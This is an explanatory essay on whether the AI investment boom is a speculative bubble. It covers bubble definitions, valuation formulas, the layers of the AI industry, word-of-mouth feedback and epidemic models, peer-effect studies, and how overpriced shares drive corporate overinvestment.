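# Speculative bubbles and the AI investment boom: word-of-mouth feedback, overbuilding and safety

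## What a speculative bubble is and what AI investors are buying

A speculative bubble is a rise in an asset's price that sustains itself. People hear that others have made money, some of them buy, and their buying pushes the price up again. Economists have used the term for tulip bulbs in seventeenth-century Holland, internet shares in the late 1990s and American houses in the 2000s. Since 2025, investors and central banks have asked whether it also applies to investment in artificial intelligence. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs model that puts AI-related capital spending (money spent on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings) at about $765 billion in 2026 and about $1.6 trillion in 2031.

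Whether the AI investment boom is a bubble depends on how much AI will earn, which nobody knows yet. It also depends on the definition of "bubble", which economists disagree about.

### Price, return and fundamental value

A share is a part of the ownership of a company, and its price is what the latest buyer paid. The owner can get money from it by collecting dividends, which are cash payments from the company, or by selling it. The return is the dividends plus any change in price, as a percentage of what the owner paid. An investor who buys at $50, collects a $5 dividend and sells a year later for $50 has earned 10 percent.

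An asset's fundamental value is the cash it will pay its owner, discounted for time and risk. On 2 December 2026 the US government's ten-year debt yielded 5.08 percent a year, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). At that rate $61 grows to $100 in ten years, so a safe promise of $100 in ten years is worth about $61 today. A risky company has to offer investors a higher return. If they want 15 percent a year, the same $100 is worth only about $25 today. Much of the profit that investors hope for from AI lies years ahead, so an AI company's fundamental value can change a lot when interest rates change, even if forecasts about AI stay the same.

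The economist Robert Shiller's Nobel lecture, published as Shiller (2014), *Speculative Asset Prices*, gives the simplest formula for a market in which price equals fundamental value:

P = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

P is today's price, each D is the dividend that investors expect in a future year, given all public information, and r is the yearly return they require. If the dividend never changes, the sum simplifies to D/r. For example, if investors require a 10 percent return, a share that pays $5 a year forever is worth $50.

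### Three definitions that can disagree

One definition of a bubble is the part of an asset's price that exceeds its fundamental value. Wang and Chen write this as P = F + B, where P is the price, F is the fundamental value and B is the bubble. Suppose the $50 share trades at $80, so that B is $30. A buyer who requires a 10 percent return needs $88 a year from now. The dividend supplies $5, so the share has to sell for $83. F is still $50, so B has to grow from $30 to $33, or by 10 percent. In general, B today must equal the discounted value of what investors expect B to be tomorrow. Buyers don't have to be foolish to pay this price. Even if they see a one-in-five chance that B will vanish within the year, they will pay $80, provided B reaches $41.25 if it survives. The more likely a bubble of this kind is to burst, the faster it has to grow while it lasts.

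Under Joseph Stiglitz's 1990 definition, as Wang and Chen report it, a price contains a bubble if it is high today because investors expect to resell at a higher price tomorrow, and fundamentals do not account for the price.

Shiller describes a bubble as a social epidemic in which "news of price increases spurs investor enthusiasm which spreads by psychological contagion". Stories that might justify the price increases spread too, drawing in more and more people who may doubt the asset's real value but envy the winners and feel a gambler's excitement. Shiller does not think these investors are crazy, and he does not say that a bubble must end in a sudden burst. The stock-market booms that ended in 1929, 2000 and 2007 all reinflated within a few years.

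Now take a share in a company that rents out AI chips, and suppose that its fundamental value really is $50.

Several pension funds, working separately, have made the same over-optimistic forecast of rental prices. They pay $80 for the share and plan to hold it for decades. The price is $30 above fundamental value, so this is a bubble under the accounting definition. It is not a bubble in Stiglitz's sense, because none of the funds hopes to resell, or in Shiller's, because none was swayed by other people's enthusiasm.

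The share could instead have been neglected at $30 until a few early gains got people talking, and their talk raised the price to $50. This would fully match Shiller's description of an epidemic, yet the price would be exactly right and B would be zero.

Or suppose that a few professional traders pay $80 because each expects to sell at $83, while knowing that the dividends justify only $50. This is a bubble under both Stiglitz's definition and the accounting one, even though there is no contagion.

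Shiller suspects that the long dispute over whether bubbles exist comes partly from the lack of a widely accepted definition. The choice of definition also matters for AI. Someone deciding whether to buy Nvidia shares needs to know about B. Contagion matters for the separate question of whether the boom feeds on itself, and the answer could be yes even if the shares turned out to be cheap.

### Why nobody can look up the fundamental value

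In those examples F was $50 by assumption. For a real company, an analyst has to forecast every future dividend and choose a discount rate, and small changes in either can change the estimate of F a lot. An analyst who expects a flat dividend of $5 a year and requires a 10 percent return values the share at $50, and so sees a $30 bubble in the $80 price. A second analyst who also requires 10 percent but expects the $5 dividend to grow by 3.75 percent a year gets $5/(0.10 − 0.0375), which is exactly $80. A third might expect a flat $5 but think a 6.25 percent return is enough for the risk, which also gives $80. Investors can't tell from the price alone which analyst is right.

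Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics with Shiller, made this into a general objection, now known as the joint-test problem. To test whether a market prices shares correctly, a researcher needs a model of the returns that investors should expect. If prices do not match the model, either the market or the model is wrong, and the test cannot show which. Wang and Chen accept that this problem applies fully to AI shares. A share may look expensive because it is overpriced, or because the analyst left out a future line of business or misjudged the risk.

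Shiller spent years looking for a more informative test. Fama's 1964 thesis had found almost no link between one day's price change and the next in the 30 shares of the Dow Jones index (the average correlation was 0.03), and many economists took such results as evidence that prices were rational. Shiller objected that a market driven entirely by fads could look just as unpredictable from day to day. His own tests compared how much prices moved with how much later dividends could justify, and they suggested that news about fundamentals explained only a minor part of the movement in the American stock market. I doubt that these tests are decisive.

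The tests reject the simplest formula, in which r is constant, but a defender of rational markets can reply that the return investors require varies over time. Critics raised many objections, including this one, and Shiller leaves it to the profession to judge.

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, illustrates the difficulty. It closed on 30 October 2026 with a market value of $4.93 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Apple overtakes Nvidia to become world's most valuable company* (2026). By 19 November its value had fallen 27 percent, to $3.6 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The Taiwanese broadcaster SETN's *全球50大企業洗牌！輝達遭微軟超車跌第3 台積電被這家擠下退居第7* (2026) attributed the decline to a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a general fall in share prices. Investors may have cut their profit forecasts, since angry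 lawmakers can restrict a company's sales. They may also have started to require a higher return, or their enthusiasm may have faded. Any mixture of these would produce the same fall.

Evidence can still support claims about bubbles. Wang and Chen propose tracking the gap between the logarithm of the price and the logarithm of the estimated fundamental value (0.47 for a share at $80 with an estimate of $50). A lasting and widening gap, combined with accelerating prices, extreme sentiment and disappointing revenue, is better evidence than any one of those signs alone. Researchers can also study contagion without estimating fundamental value, by asking investors why they bought and whom they had been talking to, but they can't learn from this whether anyone overpaid.

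### The layers of the AI industry

AI investors own claims on several different kinds of business, linked by a chain of payments. An employer subscribes to a coding assistant from an application company. Each time the assistant uses a model, the application company pays a frontier lab, one of the companies that train the most capable models. The lab rents compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs AI models, from the large cloud companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle build most AI data centres) or from smaller firms that specialise in renting out AI chips. These cloud companies and smaller firms buy chips from designers such as Nvidia and AMD. Nvidia in turn pays TSMC to manufacture its chips and companies such as SK Hynix for memory. Some companies operate at several points in this chain. Alphabet, for example, designs chips, rents out compute and owns the frontier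 lab Google DeepMind.

In some layers of the AI industry, spending has grown faster than revenue from customers, and shareholders and lenders cover the difference. Some suppliers also fund their own customers, an arrangement called circular financing.

The strength of an investor's claim varies across the layers of the AI industry. Chip makers have earned the most cash from the boom. Wang and Chen cite quarterly revenue of $81.6 billion at Nvidia, including $75.2 billion from data centres. These sales may not last, because a few customers account for most orders and may place duplicates during a shortage. A Microsoft share is largely a claim on software and cloud businesses that predate the boom. Large cloud companies do some of their AI spending to avoid losing customers, and it may earn little. Chip-rental firms and data-centre owners may still be repaying long-term loans after newer chips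 have outclassed the ones they borrowed against.

Frontier labs have fast-growing revenue but heavy and uncertain costs. Application companies range from those selling software that customers would struggle to replace to those selling thin wrappers around somebody else's model. Lenders get back at most the sum they lent plus interest, so they share the losses if demand for compute disappoints but not the gains if it soars.

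Anyone with a brokerage account can buy into most layers. Nvidia, AMD, TSMC and SK Hynix are publicly listed, as are all five large cloud companies and the chip-rental and data-centre firms CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN. Among application companies, Salesforce is listed but many start-ups are not. Among the frontier labs, Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, OpenAI remains private, and investors can buy into Google DeepMind only through Alphabet's shares. Some data-centre debt trades as bonds, and private funds hold much of the rest of that debt.

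Market value is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares, so it can change by hundreds of billions of dollars in a day without anyone putting in or taking out that much cash. OpenAI's figure below is less reliable than the others because it is a target for a private fundraising. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reported the target after OpenAI had reduced it.

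| Layer | Company | Value | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | $3.6 trillion | 19 November 2026 | ABC News |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC | $1.86 trillion | around 19 November 2026 | SETN |
| Large cloud companies | Microsoft | $3.8 trillion | 19 November 2026 | ABC News |
| Frontier labs, listed | Anthropic | $1.75 trillion | 19 November 2026 | ABC News |
| Frontier labs, private | OpenAI | $1.25 trillion (target) | 4 December 2026 | EconoTimes |

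Such figures quickly go out of date. Anthropic closed at $97.17 a share on 19 November and traded at $112.71 on the morning of 2 December, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026). If the number of shares was unchanged, the company would be worth about $2 trillion at the later price.

Trouble in one layer can reach the others within hours. On 4 December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was falling behind its internal revenue targets. OpenAI has no listed shares for investors to sell, but shares in Oracle, which supplies it with compute, fell to their lowest price in more than three years, and shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN also dropped, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). These shares are compute-linked assets, meaning that their value depends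 on demand for compute. Layers linked in this way need not be equally overpriced. In May 2026, before the autumn's falls, Wang and Chen judged that AI was a real technological revolution with bubbles in some of its layers, though their paper mostly reviews evidence and proposes tests rather than running them.

There are three main views of the boom and these prices. The word-of-mouth view is that AI shares have risen largely because earlier rises drew in new buyers, and that they will fall when new buyers run short. The reasonable-bet view is that nobody can yet know how profitable AI will be, and that a modest chance of enormous profits justifies today's prices even if most of the companies fail. The costly build-out view is that investors will lose a great deal of money on data centres and chips, but society will gain more from them than the investors lose, much as it did from railways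 whose first shareholders overpaid.

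## How word of mouth turns a price rise into a larger one

The word-of-mouth view of the AI boom depends on a feedback loop between talk, buying and prices. The loop can push prices further when people react more strongly to one another's gains, and economists have tried to model and measure how strong that reaction is.

### The loop, step by step

Suppose a company that rents out AI chips wins a large contract when its shares trade at $50. A few investors notice and buy, and the price goes to $55. Everyone who already held the shares has made 10 percent. Some of them mention their gains to friends and colleagues, and reporters write about the biggest winners. People who hear these stories feel interest and envy, and some buy, even if they have never looked at the company's accounts. Their orders push the price to $57.50, so the earlier buyers have a bigger gain to talk about.

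The higher price also changes which arguments people hear. People begin to tell what an article in The Japan Times calls "new era" stories, in which some change in the world makes the old ways of valuing shares obsolete. Shiller compares investors to the audience at a college debate, where a skilled speaker can win with either side of the motion by leaving out some facts and embellishing others. In a market, price changes determine which side sounds more convincing. Each increase reminds people of the reasons to buy, while the reasons for caution fade from memory, partly because news media slant their stories towards whatever already interests their readers. Shiller notes that almost nobody can now describe the financial panic of 1907, which anyone on the street could once have described.

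The same feedback also works when the price falls. Holders lose money and some sell, which pushes the price lower. Stories about losses replace stories about gains, and more holders sell.

Any of these steps can fail. The early winners may keep quiet, or their friends may have no savings to invest. Existing shareholders may also sell so many shares to the newcomers that the price barely moves.

### The arithmetic of feedback

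The feedback strength, g, is the further percentage price rise that follows from each 1 percent rise, through new buyers. In the example, the contract raised the price by 10 percent and the first wave of newcomers added 5 percent of the starting price, so g was 0.5. If g stays the same, that 5 percent attracts a second wave of buyers, who add 2.5 percent, and so on. With every rise measured against the starting price, the sum is:

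Total rise = 10 + 10g + 10g² + 10g³ + … = 10/(1 − g) percent

When g is 0.5, the total rise is 20 percent and the share settles at $60. When g is 0.9, the total is 100 percent and the share reaches $100. At 0.95, it is 200 percent and the share reaches $150. An analyst would struggle to tell 0.9 from 0.95 in market data, yet the boom is twice as large at 0.95. The feedback strength g is also the fraction of the total rise that comes from feedback, so at 0.9 the contract itself accounts for only a tenth of the increase.

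When feedback is stronger, the price takes longer to reach its final level. When g is 0.5, the contract and the first two waves of buyers produce 17.5 percentage points of the eventual 20 percent rise. When g is 0.9, the price is only about halfway to its final level after six waves, so people may still be buying long after everyone has forgotten the contract.

If g is 1, every wave adds another 10 percent of the starting price. If g is 1.1, the increases grow from 10 to 11 to 12.1 percent, and the formula no longer gives a total. The rise then stops only when buyers or their money run out.

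The same formula works for price falls, up to a point. When g is 0.5, bad news that lowers the price by 10 percent leads to a total fall of 20 percent. When g is 0.9, the same news leads to a total fall of 100 percent, which would make the shares worthless even if the company still paid a good dividend. Investors who care about dividends would start buying well before that, so feedback must weaken as a share gets cheap, and a constant g is only an approximation.

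The value of g determines whether word of mouth corrects an underpriced share or pushes its price too high. Suppose the contract justified a price of $60, but few investors understood this at first, so the price rose only to $55. Word of mouth would then raise it to $60 if g were 0.5, but to $100 if g were 0.9.

In this calculation, the price rises to a new level and stays there. To explain why a boom might end without bad news, a model must include the number of people who could still join the boom.

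### Why enthusiasm can fade without bad news

Epidemiologists divide a population into people who can still catch a disease, people who have it and people who have recovered. In his work on economic narratives, Shiller applies the same model to popular stories. In a market of N investors, let S be the number who have not yet caught the enthusiasm for a share and I the number of current enthusiasts. The rest have lost interest. Each month:

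New enthusiasts = bSI/N

Enthusiasts who lose interest = cI

Here b is the number of people an enthusiast would win over in a month if nobody else had heard the story, S/N is the chance that a listener is still open to it, and c is the rate at which interest fades.

With illustrative values of b = 0.6 and c = 0.2, an average enthusiast stays interested for five months, long enough to convert three people when the story is new. Among 10,000 investors, ten enthusiasts win over about six people in the first month, and two lose interest. The number of enthusiasts keeps growing until it reaches about 3,000, or 30 percent of investors. By then only a third of investors have yet to catch the enthusiasm, so enthusiasts mostly talk to people who already own the shares or have tired of them. About 600 people become enthusiasts each month at that point, and about 600 lose interest.

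From that point the number of enthusiasts falls. When 2,000 people remain to be won over, about 320 join each month and about 530 leave. Enthusiasts are running out of people to persuade, although they are as persuasive as ever and the company has not disappointed anyone. The story eventually reaches 94 percent of investors.

The outcome depends heavily on how quickly people get bored. If c were 0.4, with b unchanged, enthusiasts would never exceed about 6 percent of investors at any one time, and the story would eventually reach 58 percent. If c were above 0.6, the story would die out almost at once. A forecaster with only rough estimates of b and c could not tell whether a story would reach most investors or very few.

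The model treats b as fixed, whereas in Shiller's loop the story becomes more persuasive as the price rises and less so once the price stalls. If b changed in this way, both the boom and the decline would be steeper. The model also assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. *The Economic Effects of Social Networks* (Bailey, Cao and colleagues, 2018) found that, for the average American Facebook user, 53 percent of friends live within 50 miles. With friendships this local, enthusiasm could fade in one city while still building in another, and the national boom would be longer and flatter than the equations imply.

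Craig Burnside, Martin Eichenbaum and Sergio Rebelo built an epidemic model of the housing market in which people disagree about what houses will be worth in the long run, and the more confident tend to convert the less confident. A boom in their model usually ends in a bust if the sceptics were right, but prices can stay high if the optimists were right. The spread of a belief through conversation is therefore weak evidence that it is true.

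### Why professional investors do not stop it

Professional investors could recognise an epidemic of enthusiasm and bet against it. Shiller's 1984 model of the stock market shows why they might do this only in part. It has two groups. Ordinary investors follow fashions, and A is the amount of money, per share in existence, that they want to keep in the company. "Smart money" investors forecast correctly but dislike risk, and φ measures how much extra return they demand for bearing it. The price is then:

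P = (D₁ + φA₁)/(1 + r + φ) + (D₂ + φA₂)/(1 + r + φ)² + …

D is the expected dividend, and r is now the return that smart-money investors could earn safely elsewhere. If φ is zero, ordinary investors drop out of the formula and the price depends on dividends alone. If φ is very large, the price is whatever ordinary investors will pay.

When nothing is expected to change, the formula simplifies to (D + φA)/(r + φ). If the dividend is $5, r is 10 percent, φ is 0.1 and ordinary investors want to hold $50 per share, the price is $50. If enthusiasm raises the amount they want to hold to $110 per share, the price rises to $80. A $5 dividend on an $80 share is a return of only 6.25 percent, so the smart money sells short. It borrows and sells about 37 shares for every 100 in existence, hoping to buy them back for less. It stops there because ordinary investors might become still more enthusiastic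 and push the price to $100 before it falls. If the smart money were bolder, with φ at 0.02, it would hold the price down to $60.

The formula also includes the enthusiasm that professionals expect in the future. If they see a story spreading, they have a reason to buy early and sell to people who hear it later. The price can then start to fall while the number of enthusiasts is still growing.

One objection is that professionals who keep winning these bets should get richer until they control the market and φ falls to zero. Shiller replies that talented investors usually start with little money and need many years to accumulate enough to influence the market. By then many have retired or lost interest in the work. Luck also affects returns so much that talented investors can't easily prove their skill to ordinary savers, who might otherwise give them money to manage. The reply is plausible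 for individuals but weaker for large investment firms that outlive their founders.

### Buyers who only watch the price

A price rise can lead to further rises even if investors never speak to one another. *Extrapolation and bubbles* (Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues, 2018) models a market in which some investors, called extrapolators, expect future returns to resemble recent ones. In the simulations, 70 percent of investors are extrapolators. The other 30 percent are fundamental traders, who buy when the price is low compared with the cash the asset will pay and sell when it is high.

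Each extrapolator keeps a running average of past price changes, which the authors call the growth signal. It changes every quarter:

New signal = 0.9 × old signal + 0.1 × latest price change

Extrapolators give a weight of about 0.9 to the growth signal and about 0.1 to a "value signal", which reflects whether the asset is overpriced. The 0.9 is based on surveys of what stock-market investors expect.

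In one simulation, investors first expect the asset to pay $100 at the end of its life. After ten quiet quarters, four quarters of good news raise that expectation by $2, $4, $6 and $6, or $18 in total. The price rises by more than twice as much. The first good news lifts the price, and extrapolators respond by buying from the fundamental traders. By the third quarter of good news, the asset is so overpriced that the fundamental traders have sold everything. The model doesn't allow them to sell short, so they can't restrain the price any further. Extrapolators now trade only with each other, and each price increase makes them more eager to buy.

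The boom ends because past gains count for less as they get older. If the growth signal stands at $5 a quarter, the price has to rise by another $5 to keep it there. A rise of only $2 lowers the signal to $4.70. Once the good news stops, the price is unlikely to keep rising fast enough. The signal weakens, extrapolators buy less, and the price begins to fall. Extrapolators then expect the fall to continue. The fundamental traders come back about two and a half years after leaving and buy the asset cheaply. News takes a long time to have its full effect. A dollar of good news adds $0.90 to the overpricing after one quarter and $2.33 after four.

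Large bubbles are rare in the model because they need several pieces of very good news close together. Overpricing of more than $10 occurs about once every 17 years and lasts about a year.

Barberis and colleagues also wanted to explain why people trade so much during bubbles, since nobody would want to sell if everyone were equally excited. They propose that each extrapolator wavers a little in how much weight to give the value signal. In quiet times the growth and value signals roughly agree, so the wavering hardly matters, but at the height of a boom they conflict sharply. Suppose the growth signal alone would lead an investor to hold 3.8 shares, and the value signal alone would lead them to short 20. With a weight of 0.10 on value, the investor holds about 1.4 shares. If the weight drifts up to 0.13, the investor sells about half of them to someone whose weight has drifted down.

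This implies trading should be heaviest after large gains, but only during bubbles. The paper correlates the amount of trading each month with the return over the previous year in four episodes. A correlation of 1 would mean the two moved together perfectly.

| Episode | Correlation around the bubble | Correlation in the two years afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| US utility shares, late 1920s | 0.59 | −0.03 |
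| Internet shares, late 1990s | 0.73 | −0.14 |
| US houses, mid-2000s | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| An oil fund, 2007–2008 | 0.83 | 0.15 |

The pattern is clear, and a standard rival model, in which investors only disagree about the news, gives a correlation near zero. But the paper selects four episodes that many people already regarded as bubbles, and it acknowledges that economists still dispute whether the rise in the oil price was a bubble. These cases can't show how often the pattern appears in booms that turn out to be justified.

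Their evidence on who was trading is weaker. They scored mutual funds (which pool savers' money to buy shares) from 1 to 10 by how well their existing holdings had recently performed, and treated high scorers as likely extrapolators. The average score of the funds trading internet shares peaked at 8.45 in December 1999 and fell to 5.75 two years later. Part of this would have happened anyway, because any fund that already held internet shares in 1999 was holding recent winners, whatever its reasons for buying them.

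Large bubbles still form in a version of the model without the ban on short selling, in which fully rational traders can bet against the extrapolators. Those traders know that extrapolators who are excited today will probably still be excited next quarter, so betting heavily against them doesn't pay.

*Diagnostic bubbles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) produces similar booms with investors who overreact to evidence about an asset's value rather than mechanically extrapolating its price. If the evidence justifies raising an estimate from $50 to $55, they raise it to $60. Earlier work by Bordalo and colleagues on professional forecasts suggested overreaction of roughly this size. Investors also treat a rising price as a sign that other people have good information, and they overreact to that too. In a survey they would look like extrapolators while the boom was building. Speculation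 makes the boom larger, because each investor expects to resell to somebody even more optimistic. The boom ends when the good news becomes familiar, again without any bad news.

When surveys show that investors expect more gains after a price rise, there are several possible explanations. The investors may be following the price trend, overreacting to real progress at the company, or repeating what a friend told them. Researchers need evidence about who knew whom to tell these explanations apart.

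### Studies of investors who know each other

People who know each other often buy the same shares for reasons that have nothing to do with their conversations. They may read the same newspaper or work in the same industry. A good study has to separate social influence from these shared causes.

Hong, Kubik and Stein (2005), in *Thy Neighbor's Portfolio*, tested whether an American mutual fund's trades followed those of rival companies' funds in the same city more closely than the trades of funds elsewhere did. They reasoned that managers in the same city meet at conferences and other events. The study covered trades in the 2,000 largest American stocks between March 1997 and December 1998. The sample contained 1,635 funds by the end of that period, and they looked for local influence in the 15 cities with at least six fund companies.

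When funds run by other companies in a city raised a stock's share of their portfolios by 1 percentage point, a fund in that city raised its own share by about 0.13 points more than a fund in another city did. For instance, if Putnam and other Boston fund companies increased their average holding of Intel from 1 to 2 percent while funds in the rest of the country kept theirs unchanged, a typical manager at Fidelity, also in Boston, would go from 1 to about 1.13 percent. The effect was in the same direction in all 15 cities. Excluding stocks from the fund's own region hardly changed the effect, so a shared taste for local companies can't explain it.

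Shared sources of information could also explain the results. Managers in one city may read the same business column, which the study treats as close to word of mouth. Companies might also have briefed a city's managers together. Private briefings are a less likely explanation, because the results were similar after a 2000 American rule required companies to tell all investors important news at the same time.

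More importantly, Hong and colleagues did not connect the trades with later returns, so they could not tell whether managers were passing on exuberance or useful facts. Pool, Stoffman and Yonker (2015) made that connection in *The People in Your Neighborhood*. They found that managers living in the same neighbourhood had much more similar portfolios than managers living in different parts of the same city. Buying the stocks that neighbouring managers bought, and betting against those they sold, earned a positive risk-adjusted return. So at least among professionals, some of the talk carried valuable information, and trading on it would have moved prices closer to fundamental value.

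Bailey and colleagues studied something closer to the kind of influence Shiller describes. They linked anonymised Facebook friendships to property records in Los Angeles County, covering 1.4 million people and 525,000 house sales. Two neighbours may have friends in different parts of the country, where house prices have moved differently. The study used only the experiences of friends in distant housing markets, because nearby friends see the same local prices as the person being studied.

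Renters were more likely to buy a home if house prices had done better where their friends lived. When average price growth there from 2008 to 2010 was 5 percentage points higher, a renter's chance of owning a home by 2012 was 3 points higher. The typical chance was 18 percent. Among buyers, those whose friends lived in places with 5 points more price growth over the previous two years bought houses that were 1.6 percent larger and paid 2.3 percent more for the same property.

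The authors tried to rule out other causes, such as a technology boom that might raise both a Los Angeles engineer's salary and house prices near friends in Silicon Valley. The results held when they looked only at retired people and at those in professions such as teaching that do not cluster in particular regions. In a survey of 1,242 Los Angeles users, more than half said they regularly talked to friends about investing in housing. People whose friends had seen better price growth were more likely to think local property was a good investment, and the link was stronger among those who regularly talked about investing in housing.

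These buyers do not seem to have learned anything useful about Los Angeles from their friends, whose experiences affected them just as much when prices in the friends' areas had no particular connection with later prices in Los Angeles. Bailey and colleagues could not determine whether the cause was contagious sentiment or overconfidence in weak evidence.

The effects are smaller than they first appear, because a 5-point difference is unusually large. Between 2008 and 2010, the average price change among a person's friends ranged from −10.1 percent near the bottom of the sample to −5.2 percent near the top. The 3-point effect therefore compares renters whose friends saw some of the largest price falls with renters whose friends saw some of the smallest. Nearly all of those friends had seen prices fall, so the renters may have been responding to smaller losses, whereas a boom depends on people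 responding to gains.

Dividing 2.3 by 5 gives a response of 0.46 percent for each percentage point, but this is not a good estimate of g. It comes from comparing buyers with different friends in the same housing market, and one buyer can pay 2.3 percent more without changing what anyone else pays. It also concerns houses, which most people buy rarely and with borrowed money. Feedback in shares could be much faster, because someone can buy them on a phone within minutes of hearing a story. It could also be weaker, because professionals trade against it. *Social Networks and Housing Markets* (2016), an earlier version of the research, reports that the individual responses were large enough to affect prices and the number of sales across whole counties. This supports the idea that talk can affect prices, but it does not give a feedback strength for shares.

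In *Peer performance and stock market entry*, Kaustia and Knüpfer (2012) found that people were more likely to start investing in shares if others in their area had recently earned good returns, particularly where there were more opportunities to learn from others. They considered several other explanations, including media coverage and the performance of the market as a whole, but none seemed to account for the result. They observed local returns but not conversations, so they had to infer that people were talking about their gains.

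When local investors lost money, larger losses did not make newcomers less likely to enter the market. Kaustia and Knüpfer think this is because people keep quiet about investments that went badly. Gelman and Hirshleifer also found that investors influence others to buy but not to sell, and that more social contact strengthened this influence most for risky stocks and those with high returns.

These findings fit the upward half of Shiller's loop better than the downward half. If losers say little, word of mouth can't spread a panic as well as it spread the boom. Housing provides some evidence the other way, since Bailey and colleagues found that homeowners were more likely to sell and become renters when their friends' house prices had done badly. But house prices are public, and a friend in a falling market can't easily hide the fall. Share prices are public too, so a crash may depend more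 on extrapolators watching the price fall than on investors telling their friends about their losses.

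## How high share prices lead companies to build too much

Feedback between word of mouth and prices can make a share expensive without changing anything the company does. If an investor pays $80 for a share worth $50, the seller gains the $30 that the buyer loses, and the trade wastes no steel or electricity. Overinvestment, which means building assets that cost more than the value they will return, does waste such resources.

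A company may overinvest even when its shares are cheap, because its managers misjudge demand. Badly overpriced shares also may not lead a company to build anything extra. Gilchrist, Himmelberg and Huberman (2005), in *Do Stock Price Bubbles Influence Corporate Investment?*, point out that Amazon and Yahoo sold surprisingly little of their stock to the public during the internet boom, despite very high share prices.

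When a company's shares are overpriced, it may invest too much because it can sell shares to pay for projects, because it can borrow more easily, or because its managers build things to please shareholders. Companies may also build because they fear falling behind their rivals, even if nobody's shares are overpriced.

### Selling overpriced shares

Suppose a company is worth $100 and has 100 shares, so each share is worth $1, but the shares trade at $2. The company sells 5 new shares for $10 and spends the money on a project worth only $7. The company is now worth $107 and has 105 shares, each worth about $1.019, so the old shareholders' stake has risen from $100 to about $101.90. The new buyers paid $10 for shares worth about $5.10. Of the $4.90 they lost, $3 was lost on the project and $1.90 went to the old shareholders.

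The old shareholders' stake would have been worth even more, about $104.76, if the company had put the $10 in the bank. The example therefore explains why they might tolerate a bad project, but not why managers would choose one. Gilchrist and colleagues answer that investors overvalue a company's business but not its cash. An enthusiast might pay $1.40 for a share of a data centre worth a dollar, but not for a dollar in a bank account, so the company has to build more data centres to sell more of what investors overvalue.

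In their model, investors disagree about what the company is worth. Their estimates are right on average, but the pessimists can't sell short, so the optimists set the price. Managers know the true value and act for the old shareholders. Let R be the ratio of price to fundamental value, and n the fraction of the company that new shareholders buy. Each dollar of true value that the company builds is then worth this much to the old shareholders:

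(1 − n) + nR = 1 + n(R − 1) dollars

If R is 1.4 and n is 0.14, the result is $1.056. Suppose also that money costs the company 10 percent a year and its equipment loses 10 percent of its value each year. Without overpricing, equipment has to earn 20 percent of its cost annually to be worth buying. With overpricing, the required figure is:

1.10/1.056 − 0.90 = 14.2 percent

The company will now build projects that earn, say, 16 percent, even though they are worth less than they cost. If it sells only 7 percent of itself at the same inflated price, a project must earn 17 percent. How much the company overinvests therefore depends on how many shares it sells as well as how overpriced they are.

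Selling more shares lowers the price a company gets for all its new shares, so managers stop selling while the price is still above fundamental value, much as a monopolist limits output to keep prices up. A large bubble can therefore persist even when the company sells shares to profit from it, and may cause little overinvestment.

Overpriced shares can also pay for good projects. If the $10 project had been worth $12 and the company had no other way to fund it, the same share sale would have created $2 of value. Campello and Graham, in *Do Stock Prices Influence Corporate Decisions?*, studied manufacturers outside the technology industry during the 1990s technology bubble. Those that normally struggled to raise money sold shares at high prices, invested some of the proceeds and saved some. Their extra investment may have been wasteful or may have gone to good projects they couldn't fund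 earlier.

### Easier borrowing and pleasing shareholders

A high share price can also make lenders willing to lend a company more. A bank that will lend up to a quarter of a company's market value would lend $25 to a company valued at $100, and $50 if the valuation doubled. But the company has to repay the loan in full, so if it borrows $10 at a fair interest rate for a project worth $7, its existing shareholders lose $3. Easier borrowing lets over-optimistic managers build more, but it gives clear-sighted managers no reason to build projects worth less than they cost unless lenders charge too little for the risk.

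Polk and Sapienza (2009), in *The Stock Market and Corporate Investment*, propose a reason that requires neither new shares nor new loans. If investors are overexcited about a certain kind of project, a company can raise its share price by starting one. Shareholders who sell before the excitement fades make a profit, even if the project loses money. Polk and Sapienza call this catering. In their model, managers treat each dollar of a project's true value as if it were worth:

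1 + αq/(q + p) dollars

Here α is the degree of overpricing, q is the rate at which shareholders sell and p is the rate at which the overpricing fades. If shares are 40 percent overpriced and q equals p, the result is $1.20. Managers will then spend a dollar on a project worth as little as 83 cents. If shareholders plan to hold for decades, q is close to zero and managers have almost no incentive to fund such projects.

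Building can also feed back into share prices. *Wall Street and Silicon Valley* (Angeletos, Lorenzoni and Pavan, 2007) models a market in which investors treat total business investment as a clue to how profitable companies will be, while companies base their investment partly on the share prices they expect. Investors may then mistake business investment prompted by high share prices for independent evidence that those prices are right.

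### Evidence from earlier booms

Polk and Sapienza cite an estimate by Chirinko and Schaller that Japan's share-price bubble of 1987–1989 raised business investment by about 6 to 9 percent. Any such estimate is difficult because share prices may rise when companies have good opportunities. Investment would then rise too, and might not be wasteful at all.

Gilchrist and colleagues tried to get around this by measuring disagreement instead of prices. In their model, more disagreement among investors means more overpricing, so they used the spread of stock analysts' profit forecasts as a stand-in for disagreement. They first compared companies on the Nasdaq exchange, which many people associate with the internet bubble, with companies on the New York Stock Exchange. In the late 1990s, disagreement, share sales and investment all rose sharply at Nasdaq companies relative to the others. In 1999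 the Nasdaq companies' revenue began to collapse relative to their capital, yet their investment kept rising. Overinvestment would produce this pattern, but so would building before customers arrived.

They then followed individual companies from 1986 to 2000, using 18,421 yearly observations. To allow for real opportunities, they looked only at increases in disagreement that were not explained by a company's current ratio of sales to capital. After such an increase, companies sold more shares and invested more, and the effect on investment was largest a year later. Improved sales could account for a third to a half of the extra investment.

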